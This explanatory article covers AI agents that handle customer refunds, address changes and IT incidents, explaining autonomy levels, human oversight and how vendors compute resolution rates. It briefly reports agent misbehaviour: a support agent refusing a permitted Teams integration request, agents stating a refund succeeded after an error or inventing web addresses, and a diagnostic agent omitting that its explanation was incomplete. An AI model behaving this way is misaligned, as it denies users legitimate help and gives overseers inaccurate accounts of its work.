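# Autonomous AI agents in customer service and IT operations: what runs without a person, and what oversight it needs

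## What an AI agent is, and what "without human intervention" means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through other software and reads the result, until it finishes the task or stops. Companies now use agents to answer customers, change orders, issue refunds, reset passwords and diagnose faults in live computer systems, often with no employee approving each step.

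The word "agent" has no settled definition, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges. The framework, written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that deploy agents, says they commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) heard Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic define agents more briefly at a workshop, as "models using tools in a loop".

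### How the loop works

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software and giving it a goal (such as a customer's message or an IT ticket), written rules and a list of tools. Each tool is another program, such as an order lookup or a command that restarts a server, and the list describes what each tool does and what information it needs.

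When the model needs a tool, it writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format with the tool's name and details such as an order number. The surrounding software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then makes another call, writes to the customer or ends the task. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* stresses that the returned result is important because it lets the agent check its progress against a fact from outside. Developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, so that an agent that isn't making progress doesn't keep running.

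Some products sold as agents don't work this way. Anthropic uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and "workflow" for those in which the model carries out steps that a programmer has fixed in code. According to IMDA, most business deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

### One request, handled three ways

Suppose a customer wants to change the delivery address on an order.

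A scripted chatbot matches a customer's message to a template and replies with the template's text, perhaps with a link to the account page, but it doesn't change the customer's order. IBM's *A guide to AI customer service chatbots* dates this kind of chatbot to the early days of e-commerce. *Better customer service with AI agents*, an IBM explainer by Hayes and Downie, makes the same distinction, saying that chatbots answer questions one at a time while agents also act. IBM sells both kinds of product.

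A fixed automation script does change the order. The customer types the order number and the new address into a form, and the script checks that the parcel has not shipped and replaces the old address. It follows the same steps every time. Scripts like this were running without an employee's involvement long before AI agents existed. But a customer who has lost the order number cannot continue, because the programmer wrote no step for that case.

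*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete example of an agent. It is a test environment built around an imaginary shop, with a second language model playing the customers. The shop's agent has fifteen tools, seven of which can alter records. Its written rules require it to verify the customer's identity, to change only orders that are still pending, to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes, and to pass the customer to a person only when the request is outside its powers.

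In one run, the agent corrects a customer's address through a sequence of steps that nobody had programmed. The customer, Mei Patel, thinks she mistyped her address but cannot remember her email, so the agent asks for her name and postcode to find her account. It finds two orders and asks which one she means. She does not know the order number and remembers only that the order contained a jigsaw puzzle. The agent opens both orders, finds the puzzle in one of them and reads out the address, 443 Maple Drive, which should be 445. It offers to correct that order and her default address, and after she agrees, it makes two tool calls, one for each record.

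The agent also got the case wrong. Patel's other order had the same wrong house number, and the agent didn't correct it, even though it had already opened that record. The customer's instructions in the test were to get every order corrected, so Yao and colleagues counted the run as a failure. The form would have stopped before it could make this mistake. The agent was free to work around a forgotten email and a missing order number, but that freedom also left it to judge how much of the problem it had been asked to solve.

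### What an agent can reach, and whether it must ask

Two settings determine how much an agent does alone, and product descriptions often conflate them. The first is reach, meaning which systems the agent can access through its tools and whether it can only read from them or also write to them. The second is how much it may decide for itself before it has to ask someone. IMDA calls them "action-space" and "autonomy". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls them agency and autonomy, and uses an example to show that they can vary independently. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has very little reach, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. Another agent may have many tools and still stop to ask for the user's opinion.

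Without the seven tools that alter records, the shop's agent could find Patel's wrong address but only report it. Yao and colleagues tested an agent that has those tools but must get a yes before using them. This requirement is weaker than it looks because it exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, whereas the shop's software blocks the exchange of an undelivered item whatever the model requests. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could act without asking and still pass their test.

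The two settings also affect risk differently. In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how bad a mistake would be, while its autonomy affects how likely a mistake is. A company worried about refunds can therefore cap the amount to limit the harm from a mistake, require approval to make mistakes less likely, or do both.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise with the model's ability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. But consulting takes someone's time, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. The compromise is for the agent to ask only about consequential actions, but then a person or the agent itself has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this among their open problems.

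### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" is the usual term for requiring a person to approve or take part before an action happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses are used as training data. With a "human on the loop", the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

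Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a question about cause: would the action still happen if the person did nothing? If not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If it would, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. For example, a supervisor is a gate if a refund waits for their click, and a switch if it goes out after ten minutes unless they object. The two screens might look almost identical, and older scales of automation treat the two arrangements as a small step apart, but if the supervisor is away, the first refund waits and the second goes out.

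Under Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if that person signs mechanically. But Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, including Baum, conclude in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) that a sign-off given as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

It also matters which human is in the loop. Under the shop's rules, nothing could change until Patel said yes, but no employee of the shop was involved. A company can truthfully describe such a system both as having a human in the loop and as running without its staff.

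### A scale of autonomy

Researchers have graded automation since Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out several rival scales for AI. Feng and colleagues' five levels suit service and IT work because they describe what the user does. Companies can also use these levels directly in risk assessments, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them for agents that organisations build in-house.

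| Level | User's role | How the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for a sign-off, a password or an obstacle it cannot clear |
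| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop |

The address change belongs at level 4. The agent worked out the steps and came back to Patel for missing details and a yes.

An IT task at Dayos, a Singapore automation company, belongs there too. IMDA presents the company's handling of its own IT tickets as a case study. When a connection between two of Dayos's systems fails, its agent reads the logs, queries the systems involved, identifies a probable cause and proposes a repair. A qualified engineer must approve the repair before it runs.

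Of the two approvers, the engineer has the expertise to question the diagnosis, while Patel could judge only what the agent showed her. The agent never mentioned that her other order had the same fault. It is also hard to decide whose role to grade. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Patel fits that definition exactly, but the engineer fits it only loosely, since a colleague may have filed the ticket. The address change would be close to level 5 if it were graded by the role of the shop's own staff.

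### Three meanings of "without human intervention"

Hayes and Downie write that agents can resolve issues "with minimal human intervention". This may mean that nobody approves each action, that nobody watches while the agent works, or that nobody checks afterwards. These are separate claims, and a resolution rate (the share of cases that a company counts as solved by the agent alone) doesn't show which of them are true.

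Password resets at Dayos run without an engineer's approval but are subject to later review. The agent proposes an action, and the employee who requested the reset confirms or objects. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly. Resets are in the company's lowest risk tier, along with access requests and status inquiries. Dayos says this tier makes up 60% of its tickets.

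People can also switch from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on Anthropic's study of how people use its programming agent. Experienced users tended to move from in the loop to on the loop: they stopped approving each action but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. A programmer with one agent is well placed to do this, but it is much less clear that a supervisor could do it across hundreds of simultaneous customer conversations.

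Later review also comes too late to stop the action under review. Baum and Laux point out that periodic log checks can change only what the system does next. Their test is whether a person can intervene before the action takes effect, however long that takes. A clerk who reviews the day's refunds the next morning can stop any of them if the company has held the money overnight, but can only audit them if the money has already gone. Dayos accepts review after the fact for password resets because every action in that tier is reversible. When an action can't be undone, even a prompt message to a manager afterwards comes too late, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes a question put to a person at that point as notification, not control.

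Faas and colleagues nevertheless expect after-the-fact review of large volumes of AI activity to become common, because it scales where live supervision does not.

People can shape what an agent does by setting limits beforehand, even if no one approves its actions, watches it live or reviews its work later. Baum and Laux count this as human control too, provided that someone revisits the limits in light of how the system behaves. At Dayos, the agent may not touch production deployments, security changes or permission changes, which make up about 10% of tickets, and this limit holds even when no one is on duty.

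These distinctions matter more the more often the agent is wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) contrast coding assistants, whose output a programmer reviews before it takes effect, with customer-service bots and unattended workflows, whose output is the final action. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

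### Why customer service and IT operations belong together

Customer service and IT operations give an AI agent similar work. Requests arrive in large numbers, and many of them repeat. Written rules cover the common ones. Customer service has refund policies, and IT has runbooks, which are written procedures for known kinds of fault. The agent uses tools that change live records or running systems, so a mistake takes effect at once. Password resets and access requests belong to both fields, since an employee who asks the IT desk for help is in effect its customer. Hayes and Downie describe agents that process both customer and employee queries.

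Anthropic says customer support suits agents particularly well because it combines conversation with action, software can already issue refunds and update tickets, and a company can measure whether the customer's problem was solved. Most of this also applies to IT. The biggest difference is that when a server fails, there is no customer to correct the agent, the way Patel did when it read out the wrong house number. The agent has to work out what is wrong from logs and measurements alone.

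## How an agent handles a customer's case

Most customer service cases require an agent to answer a question, look something up in an account, or change something there. A refund usually requires all three, so one refund request can show how an agent handles a case from start to finish.

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her headphones arrived broken and she wants her money back. They cost $60, and the shop lets its agent refund up to $100 without asking an employee.

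### From the complaint to the refund

The agent first reads the message and assigns it to a type of case, here a refund for damaged goods, which determines the instructions and tools it uses next. A single phrase can make it choose the wrong type. Salesforce, which sells customer management software, has run its own agent, Agentforce, on its help site since October 2024. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* (2025) reports that the agent at first mistook questions about "live chat" for requests to speak to a person. After it also recommended a competitor's product, the team told it not to discuss competitors. It then refused to help a customer connect Microsoft Teams, so the team replaced the ban with an instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest. Such a loose instruction would be risky in a refund case, because the shop's interest may be to keep the money.

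The agent then has to establish who is writing and match them to one customer record. If the customer has logged in, the website has already done this. Otherwise the agent finds the record from an email address or order number and checks the customer's details against it, as the test shop's agent did with Mei Patel's name and postcode. It may turn away a genuine customer who has forgotten her details, or accept a stranger who knows them. Accepting a stranger is worse, because every later step can then succeed on someone else's account. Salesforce limited its pilot to 200 users whose identity its website had already confirmed.

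Next the agent needs the shop's refund rules. A search program finds the passages in the company's policies and help articles that are most relevant to the request, and adds them to the text that the model reads. Here it should return something like "refund damaged goods reported within 30 days". If the company has several versions of the policy on file, it may return an old one. According to Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations*, the company gave its agent nearly 740,000 pieces of help content, and the agent once answered a question about a recent software update from release notes dated 2018. Bernard Slowey, the executive in charge, blamed having too many articles on the same subject, and his team deleted content that had gone unused for a year. Deleting unused content would not remove an outdated refund policy that customers still read.

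The agent reads the order through a tool call to the order system, which returns the item, price, delivery date and any earlier refund. This step is fairly reliable because the data comes from a database. The agent can still open the wrong order when a customer has several, or read a record that the warehouse has not yet updated.

The agent then compares the order with the rule and decides whether to refund, refuse or pass the case on. The headphones arrived twelve days ago and cost less than $100, so the order appears to qualify for a refund. Ordinary code can check the date and amount more reliably than a language model. In TechTarget's *Salesforce productizes its own customer service AI agent for users*, Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir says that choosing between fixed workflows and calls to a language model is one of the things Salesforce has worked out for buyers of its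 ready-made agent. The model still has to judge whether the damage fits the rule, and it may have only the customer's account as evidence.

To issue the refund, the agent sends the payment system the order number and the amount, and the system returns a confirmation or an error. The agent may send the wrong amount. If it gets no reply, it may try again and pay the customer twice, unless the payment system rejects a second refund on the same order.

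The agent then tells the customer how much she will get and when. It should take these details from the payment system's reply, but a language model can write "your refund is on its way" as easily after an error as after a success. It can also make up details. Salesforce's *How Do You Know if Your AI Agent Is Doing a Good Job?* describes a test in which the help agent's answers scored 59% for quality, just under the baseline of 60%. The team found the agent was inventing web addresses, and the score rose to 67% after a fix.

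Finally, the agent closes the case or hands it to a person. Customers rarely say they are satisfied and usually just stop writing, so the software has to infer whether the problem is solved. For handoffs, TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* recommends sending the transcript, the account history, the reason for the escalation and the actions already taken. An employee who can't see that the agent has already issued a refund may issue another.

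### Which tasks run unattended

In its guide to customer service agents, Salesforce lists refunds, password resets, shipping changes and order status checks among the tasks an agent can complete without a person, depending on the company's permissions. Companies that describe their own use of the software often make more modest claims.

Many agents start by looking up information for customers. At 1-800Accountant, customers ask the agent about the status of their tax returns, and the firm's technology chief says in Salesforce's *Beyond the Chatbot* that the agent is "helping to resolve" up to half of incoming requests. A wine platform with 74 million users and 37 service staff uses an agent for order status and account queries, according to CXM's *Salesforce’s AI Agents Now Handle Double the Volume of Its Human Ones*. If such an agent misreads a record, the customer gets a wrong answer, but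 the record doesn't change.

Letting an agent change an account is a bigger step than letting it answer questions. Salesforce lets the agent on its own help site handle password resets when customers get stuck in the self-service tool. Furnished Finder, a rental listings site, began with an assistant that answers basic questions and is considering adding account lookups, then changes to a listing's calendar. TechTarget warns that each of these steps adds risk as well as value. Salesforce (2026) announced in June that its ready-made Help Agent can answer questions and manage cases from the start, but buyers have to add actions for handling orders, appointments or accounts.

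Agents are suited to handling address changes, cancellations and refunds below a set amount because customers ask for them often, the rules are written down, and the company can undo a mistake or limit the loss. Replacing a lost bank card depends much more on the identity check than these requests do, because a thief who passes it may get a working card.

Companies usually keep disputes and exceptions for people. TechTarget lists cases that are emotional, involve a lot of policy or are likely to damage a relationship. Salesforce also sends employees every question about renewals, as well as requests to raise a customer's limit on connections to other software. These may be technically simple, but they affect what the customer has bought. In the headphone case, the agent would hand the case to a person if the order had cost $400, or if the agent had refused the refund and the customer had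 objected.

Adoption figures make these differences hard to see. In a Salesforce survey, 66% of customer service organisations said they use agentic AI. Salesforce also names PenFed, an American credit union, as a user of its products for "agentic self-service". But a PenFed executive told TechTarget in June 2026 that the credit union's agents were mostly being tested and used by employees, and that the agents gathered information more than they acted.

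### Containment, deflection and resolution

Companies summarise an agent's work with three rates, including the containment rate and the resolution rate. The containment rate is the share of conversations that never reach a person, whether or not the agent solved the problem. The resolution rate counts only those the company accepts as solved, so it depends on how the company defines "solved".

Deflection has no settled meaning. Fini's *Resolution rate*, a glossary entry from another seller of AI agents, defines deflection as contacts diverted before a person handled them, and notes that the figure doesn't show whether customers got what they needed. Salesforce's guide defines it as issues that AI resolved without an employee. A customer counted as deflected may therefore have a solution or have given up.

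In a hypothetical month with 1,000 conversations, the agent passes 250 to a person, and 100 customers give up partway. The other 650 conversations end with the agent, but 130 of those customers later return with the same problem.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that never reached a person (containment) | (650 + 100) ÷ 1,000 | 75% |
| Conversations that ended with the agent | 650 ÷ 1,000 | 65% |
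| The same, without customers who came back | (650 − 130) ÷ 1,000 | 52% |

All three rates are correct. The company could also leave the 100 abandoned conversations out of the total, which would raise the 65% rate to 72% (650 ÷ 900). Microsoft, for example, divides only by what it calls "engaged sessions".

The 52% comes closest to what a customer would call solved, and Zendesk, which sells customer service software, advises companies to leave repeat contacts out of the resolved count. But 52% may still be too high, because some customers who got a wrong answer never come back. It is also the hardest of the three figures to calculate, because the company has to recognise when a new conversation is about an old problem. If it doesn't, and the second conversation also ends with the agent, the company counts one unsolved problem as two resolutions.

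Sellers that charge by the resolution have to put their counting rules in writing. One such seller is Fin, formerly called Intercom, which Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy for about $3.6 billion. Fin charges $0.99 per resolution. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, explains that a resolution is confirmed if the customer says something like "that helped", and assumed if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more. A case therefore counts as resolved even if the customer leaves in silent frustration after an answer. A case can also count as resolved when the customer asks for a person, if the company has set Fin to collect more details first and the customer stops replying at that point. Fin removes a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation.

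An employee's reply doesn't necessarily cancel a resolution either. In a post on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a customer called bosbeest complained about this and asked why staff would write in the same chat if not to solve the problem. Intercom replied that it had described the rule wrongly at an event, and that it could still count a conversation as Fin's resolution, and charge for it, after an employee had joined in.

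Other sellers add a check by a second language model. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* credits the standard messaging agent with a resolution only after 72 hours of inactivity, and only if the model rates the agent's response as relevant. For Zendesk's advanced agents, the model assesses whether the conversation satisfied the request. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, a positive assessment from the model and no handover. These rules are stricter than counting silence as success, but a check of the conversation alone can't confirm that the $60 reached the customer's bank account. Zendesk also counts each conversation separately, even when the same customer tries again through another channel.

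Info-Tech Research Group advises buyers to write their own definition of a resolution before signing, covering repeat contacts and the work of correcting mistakes. If the number of resolutions the seller bills for keeps differing from the number that meet the buyer's definition, the group says, the pricing is misleading.

### Salesforce's figures for its own help site

Salesforce has published more about its own agent than most companies have about theirs, but its resolution rates depend on how it defines a resolution. In its list of support metrics, Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handover to a person. It tracks customer-confirmed resolutions separately, and doesn't describe any of the rates below as confirmed.

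| When and where published | Resolved | Passed to a person | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025, Salesforce | more than 84% | 4% | 500,000 conversations |
| July 2025, Salesforce | "in the 85% range" | not given | over 1 million conversations |
| Undated, Salesforce | about 76% | 5% | 1.7 million conversations |
| One September week, apparently 2025, Salesforce | 64% (39,000) | 28% (17,000) | 61,000 requests |
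| June 2026, Salesforce | 70% | not given | 4.3 million inquiries |
| Late 2026, Salesforce | more than 63%, "instantly" | not given | over 5 million conversations |

The September week is the most useful entry because it gives the counts behind the percentages. It also leaves only about 5,000 requests, or 8%, unexplained, and those may be abandoned conversations. Nesterenko, who works for a competing seller, CoSupport AI, reports in *Autonomous AI agents in customer support* that the help site's weekly counters list abandoned conversations separately and count a conversation as resolved when the agent "answered the customer's inquiry".

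The older figures are inconsistent with the published definition. If every conversation that ends without a handover is a resolution, a 4% handover rate should mean 96% resolved, not 84%, and Salesforce doesn't explain the missing 12%. In March 2025, its co-founder Parker Harris said the agent resolved 85% of queries and the remaining 15% went to people, according to CX Today's *Salesforce Resolves 85% of Its Customer Queries with Agentforce*. Tableau, a Salesforce company, gives both "more than 85%" and "nearly 80%" for the same help site in one paragraph.

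The two latest totals also probably count different things. Seventy per cent of 4.3 million is about 3.01 million resolved inquiries, and 63% of 5 million is about 3.15 million. If both figures covered everything since launch, the agent would have resolved only about 140,000 of the 700,000 conversations in between, or 20%. The resolution rate is unlikely to have fallen that far, and "instantly" may be a narrower condition.

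Some of the decline since 2025 could still be real. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that Salesforce had made it easier to reach a person, which raised the handover rate from 1% to 5%. Salesforce has since begun to separate customers who want a person from the start, but it calls them a small percentage, so they can hardly explain a rate of 28%. An agent's first users may also ask easier questions. Salesforce reported that the Japanese version of the help agent had resolved 86% of its first 12,000 conversations. An updated version of the same post, *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We’re Just Getting Started*, gives 77% after more than 50,000. If Salesforce defined resolution the same way both times, the agent resolved about 74% of the conversations after the first 12,000.

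The number of cases that still reach employees provides an independent check on these rates. Tableau says that support case volume fell by 5% after the launch, while site traffic rose by 2%. Salesforce's support team receives around two million requests a year, so a 5% drop is roughly 100,000 requests. At the 45,000 conversations a week that Salesforce reported in July 2025, an 85% rate would mean about two million resolutions a year, about 20 times the drop in requests. The agent's contribution would be larger if case volume might otherwise have grown. Even so, many of the "resolved" conversations were probably about questions that customers would otherwise have answered by searching the help site, without contacting an employee.

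Other companies' figures are harder to interpret. In an October 2025 press release on Business Wire, Salesforce said that Reddit had "deflected" 46% of support cases. Smarsh, another Salesforce customer, announced a 72% "self-service deflection rate" in *Smarsh Scales Salesforce's Agentforce After Delivering Strong Customer Support Results* (2026). Because deflection has competing meanings, neither percentage by itself shows how many problems the agent solved. CoSupport AI reports that its agent resolved 73% of chats in the third month of use at Shelterluv, which makes software for animal shelters. Its published rule counts a case as resolved if the customer doesn't reply for 72 hours, and a customer who writes after that opens a new case. In the worked example, this rule could give a result closer to 65% than to 52%.

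CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* notes that Salesforce's 70% figure has no stated time period and has not been independently audited. It advises buyers to ask how often cases reopen and customers return for each type of request. The breakdown matters because an agent that resolves nearly every order status query but few refund disputes can still have a high overall resolution rate.

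The research firm Gartner forecast in March 2025 that by 2029 agentic AI would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human intervention and cut operating costs by 30%. Salesforce's 85% isn't directly comparable, because it covers whatever customers asked, not only common issues. If 700 of the 1,000 conversations in the worked example concerned common issues, an agent that resolved 80% of those and nothing else would match Gartner's 80% but have an overall rate of 56%.

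## How an agent handles an IT fault or request

IT teams call an unplanned fault or slowdown in a live computer system an incident. The engineers who handle incidents, often called site reliability engineers (SREs), take turns being on call so that someone can respond at night. An AI agent can now do much of the early work before the on-call engineer starts.

In this example, an online shop installs a new version of its checkout service at 1:30 a.m. on half of the servers that run it. The new version has a memory leak, meaning it stores data about every order in memory and never deletes it. Memory use on those servers climbs, and a server that runs out of memory stops taking orders.

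### From the alert to the recovery

Monitoring software tracks each server's memory use and alerts both the engineer and the agent when it passes 90%, about two hours after the release. Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells an agent that works this way. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) explains that a small program signs each alarm and forwards it to the agent. The agent then starts investigating without a human prompt, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation*. But a badly chosen alarm threshold delays everything that follows. AWS gives the example of a login system whose alarm goes off only after 15 failures in 20 minutes. The AWS agent might recommend changing the threshold to 3 failures in 5 minutes.

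By this time the shop's payment page is also reporting errors, and orders are piling up in a queue. The agent has to recognise that these alerts probably have one cause. AWS's agent keeps a map of which services depend on which. AWS says the agent links duplicate tickets to one main investigation and doesn't automatically start work on the linked ones. This prevents three investigations of the same leak. But if the payment errors have a separate cause, a wrong link could leave them uninvestigated.

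The agent then gathers evidence through tool calls. It reads metrics (measurements over time, such as memory use and requests per minute), logs (records that programs write as they run), and the history of recent releases and settings changes. Memory use began to climb at 1:30, when the release went out. That is a strong clue, but when a company releases software many times a day, a release will often come shortly before a fault it didn't cause.

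So the agent lists possible causes and looks for evidence that would rule each one out.

| Possible cause | What the agent checks | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually many customers | Requests per minute | Normal for the hour |
| A lower memory limit | History of settings changes | No change |
| A bug in the new version | Memory on servers with the old and new versions | Only the new version's memory is climbing |

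An AWS engineer demonstrated an agent reasoning this way in a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. He added a field to the records in a cache, a temporary store of recent data, and released the change. The service couldn't read the new records and began to fail. The agent traced the failure to the release and found that requests bypassing the cache still succeeded, which was consistent with a problem in the cache records. The case was fairly easy because the engineer had planted the fault just before the alarm.

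Once the agent has identified the release as the cause, it has to propose a repair. Restarting the servers would empty their memory, but the leak would fill it again. Adding memory would only delay the crash. Returning to the previous version, known as a rollback, would remove the bug along with everything else in the release, and someone would still have to correct the code later. AWS lists rollback among its agent's immediate remedies for faults that follow a code change.

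The choice matters because a restart can appear to fix a fault without removing its cause. Microsoft illustrates its competing product, Azure SRE Agent, with a similar incident in which there was no recent release. A service's memory use climbs for about two hours and reaches 94%. The agent finds a record that a restart fixed a similar problem in January and proposes another. An engineer approves, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. But neither the agent nor the engineer knows why memory use was climbing, and if the service has a leak, the alert will return.

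Depending on the company's settings, the agent either carries out the repair or waits for approval. After the repair, it reads the same metrics again to check that the service has recovered, and it has to keep watching long enough for a remaining fault to show. The shop's leak took two hours to fill the memory, so five minutes after a restart the servers would look healthy even though the bug was still there.

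### Requests from employees

Employee requests are usually simpler because the employee says what she wants, so the agent has little to diagnose. For a password reset, it checks her identity and makes a tool call to the login system. For an access request, it compares her job with the rules for that system and may need her manager's approval. For a software installation, it checks that the company allows the program and has a spare licence, then installs it through the software that manages her laptop. The identity check is the weak point, as it is with a customer's lost bank card, because an impostor who passes it gets into the company's own systems.

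Dayos puts 60% of tickets in its lowest risk tier, which includes password resets and access requests. The agent may attempt these tickets without an engineer's approval, but the 60% is not the share it completes. Deciding which tickets belong in the tier also takes judgment. A request to open a restricted folder could count as an access request, which the agent may handle on its own, or as a permission change, which it may not.

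Microsoft's engineers also use their agent for some routine requests. In AbdulAziz (2026), *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, one of them calls it "a massive help" with quota requests (requests for a higher limit on computing resources), which staff used to process by hand. AbdulAziz doesn't say how many of these requests the agent completes alone.

### Why companies automate diagnosis before repair

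The wrong restart or rollback can add a second fault to the checkout service, whereas reading a memory graph doesn't change the service. Azure SRE Agent therefore starts with read-only permission, and it runs read commands immediately even when a company requires approval for changes. Reading can still expose secrets, so Microsoft blocks every command the agent might send to Key Vault, the Azure service that stores passwords and encryption keys.

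Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, describe an agent that can diagnose faults but not fix them. They built it with a company that runs its software on Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many machines. ARGUS uses four read-only data connections to read the state of those programs, their metrics and logs, and the messages that pass between them. The login credentials enforce the read-only limit, rather than the agent's instructions, so any attempt by the agent to restart a program would fail. ARGUS posts its diagnosis, with suggested fixes, in the chat channel where the engineers discuss the incident.

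Senja and colleagues planted ten faults in a test system and ran ARGUS once on each. It identified the right cause every time. Three of the faults set off the same alert for different reasons: one program was set to use a software version that didn't exist, another had a health check that always failed, and a third contained a badly written command. ARGUS told them apart by reading the settings and recent events.

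Its reports scored less well. Eight of the ten diagnoses fully met the standard for naming the exact fault, and the other two partly met it. Seven of the ten sets of suggested fixes were fully usable, one was partly usable, and two failed. One of the failed sets included looking in Amazon's software registry for a program that came from a different registry. With only ten cases, this is weak evidence that repair is harder than diagnosis. Most of the faults tested were also wrong settings, and Senja and colleagues warn that results may differ when a system is short of memory or processing power, as the shop's checkout servers are.

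The interviews support the same conclusion more clearly. Six on-call engineers at the partner company read a selection of ARGUS's reports. All six used the diagnosis to form their first idea of the problem, and all six questioned the recommended fixes. "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it," one said. They wanted to give the agent more power in stages, starting with a short list of permitted commands, and none proposed full autonomy. Their company had helped develop ARGUS, so their doubts about the fixes carry more weight than their praise.

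An agent that can only read also misses whatever its connections don't cover. In the tests, 7 of ARGUS's 82 tool calls failed, all because it lacked the necessary access, but it found enough evidence elsewhere. But in a real incident at the company, ARGUS correctly reported that a program couldn't start because its files wouldn't download, and missed the underlying cause. A clean-up rule in Amazon's registry had deleted the files, which ARGUS couldn't see because it had no connection to Amazon's systems. It didn't tell the engineer that part of the explanation was missing. An agent with permission to make repairs might have kept retrying a download that could never succeed.

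People disagree about how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. The product manager for AWS's agent argued in the talk that even a wrong diagnosis often saves time, because the agent has already explored dead ends that an engineer would have tried. An engineer interviewed by Senja and colleagues feared that an early, confident answer could send the whole team in the wrong direction. The risk is greater if engineers misread the agent's confidence. ARGUS calculates its confidence label from the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of background sources it found, so a diagnosis labelled "very high" has plenty of evidence behind it but may still be wrong.

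The benefit also depends on how well the engineer on call knows the system. The engineers estimated that ARGUS would save them 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system but only 2 to 5 minutes on routine faults. Some organisations already use automated diagnosis on a much larger scale. Senja and colleagues cite OpenDerisk, which makes more than 60,000 diagnostic runs a day, though a run may not find the cause.

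### What AWS's agent may do by itself

AWS released AWS DevOps Agent in preview in December 2025. It could investigate an incident and write a repair plan, but a person had to carry the plan out. AWS advised customers to give it read-only permissions.

That changed on August 25, 2026, when the agent gained the ability to create and modify resources, according to *What's new*, AWS's log of product changes. This ability is off by default. A customer who turns it on must still approve every change, and the agent won't delete anything even with approval. AWS has since renamed the product AWS Ops Agent and still says that approval comes before any action runs. The agent can therefore start an investigation, name a cause and propose a repair by itself, but it can't change a customer's systems without approval. On the five-level scale of autonomy, its repairs are at level 4, where the user approves.

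The agent can't make some repairs even with approval. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the new feature on two deliberately created network faults. For the first, Takayama deleted a firewall rule that let a program reach its database. The agent investigated and produced a repair plan, but couldn't carry it out because restoring that kind of rule wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. The second fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for permission to add the route, Takayama approved, and the application recovered.

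### How much runs unattended at Microsoft

Microsoft's agent can do more because customers can let it make changes without approval. Microsoft also uses the agent on its own services and has published three sets of figures for 2026.

| When | What Microsoft counted | Incidents | Working hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Incidents "mitigated" | over 35,000 | over 20,000 |
| April | Incidents "handled autonomously" in nine months | over 35,000 | over 50,000 |
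| August | Incidents processed, "up to 50%" of them resolved without a person | over 1.5 million | not given |

The August figures come from Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), which announces a free trial. The total is more than 40 times Microsoft's March total, but the two count different things. A processed incident may be one where the agent only collected evidence for an engineer, while a mitigated incident is one where the immediate harm stopped.

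The March figure is better compared with the incidents that the agent resolved alone. Half of 1.5 million is 750,000, about 21 times the March figure, but the true number may be well below that because "up to 50%" could describe only the best service or the best month. Microsoft was also using the agent more widely by August. It reported 1,300 agents in March and more than 3,000 services covered in August. Wider use could explain part of the increase but probably not all of it, so Microsoft may also have begun to count smaller problems as incidents.

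The hours saved are also hard to reconcile. For the same 35,000 incidents, the saving works out to about 34 minutes per incident using the March figures and about 86 minutes using the April figures. Microsoft doesn't explain how it estimates the time engineers would otherwise have spent.

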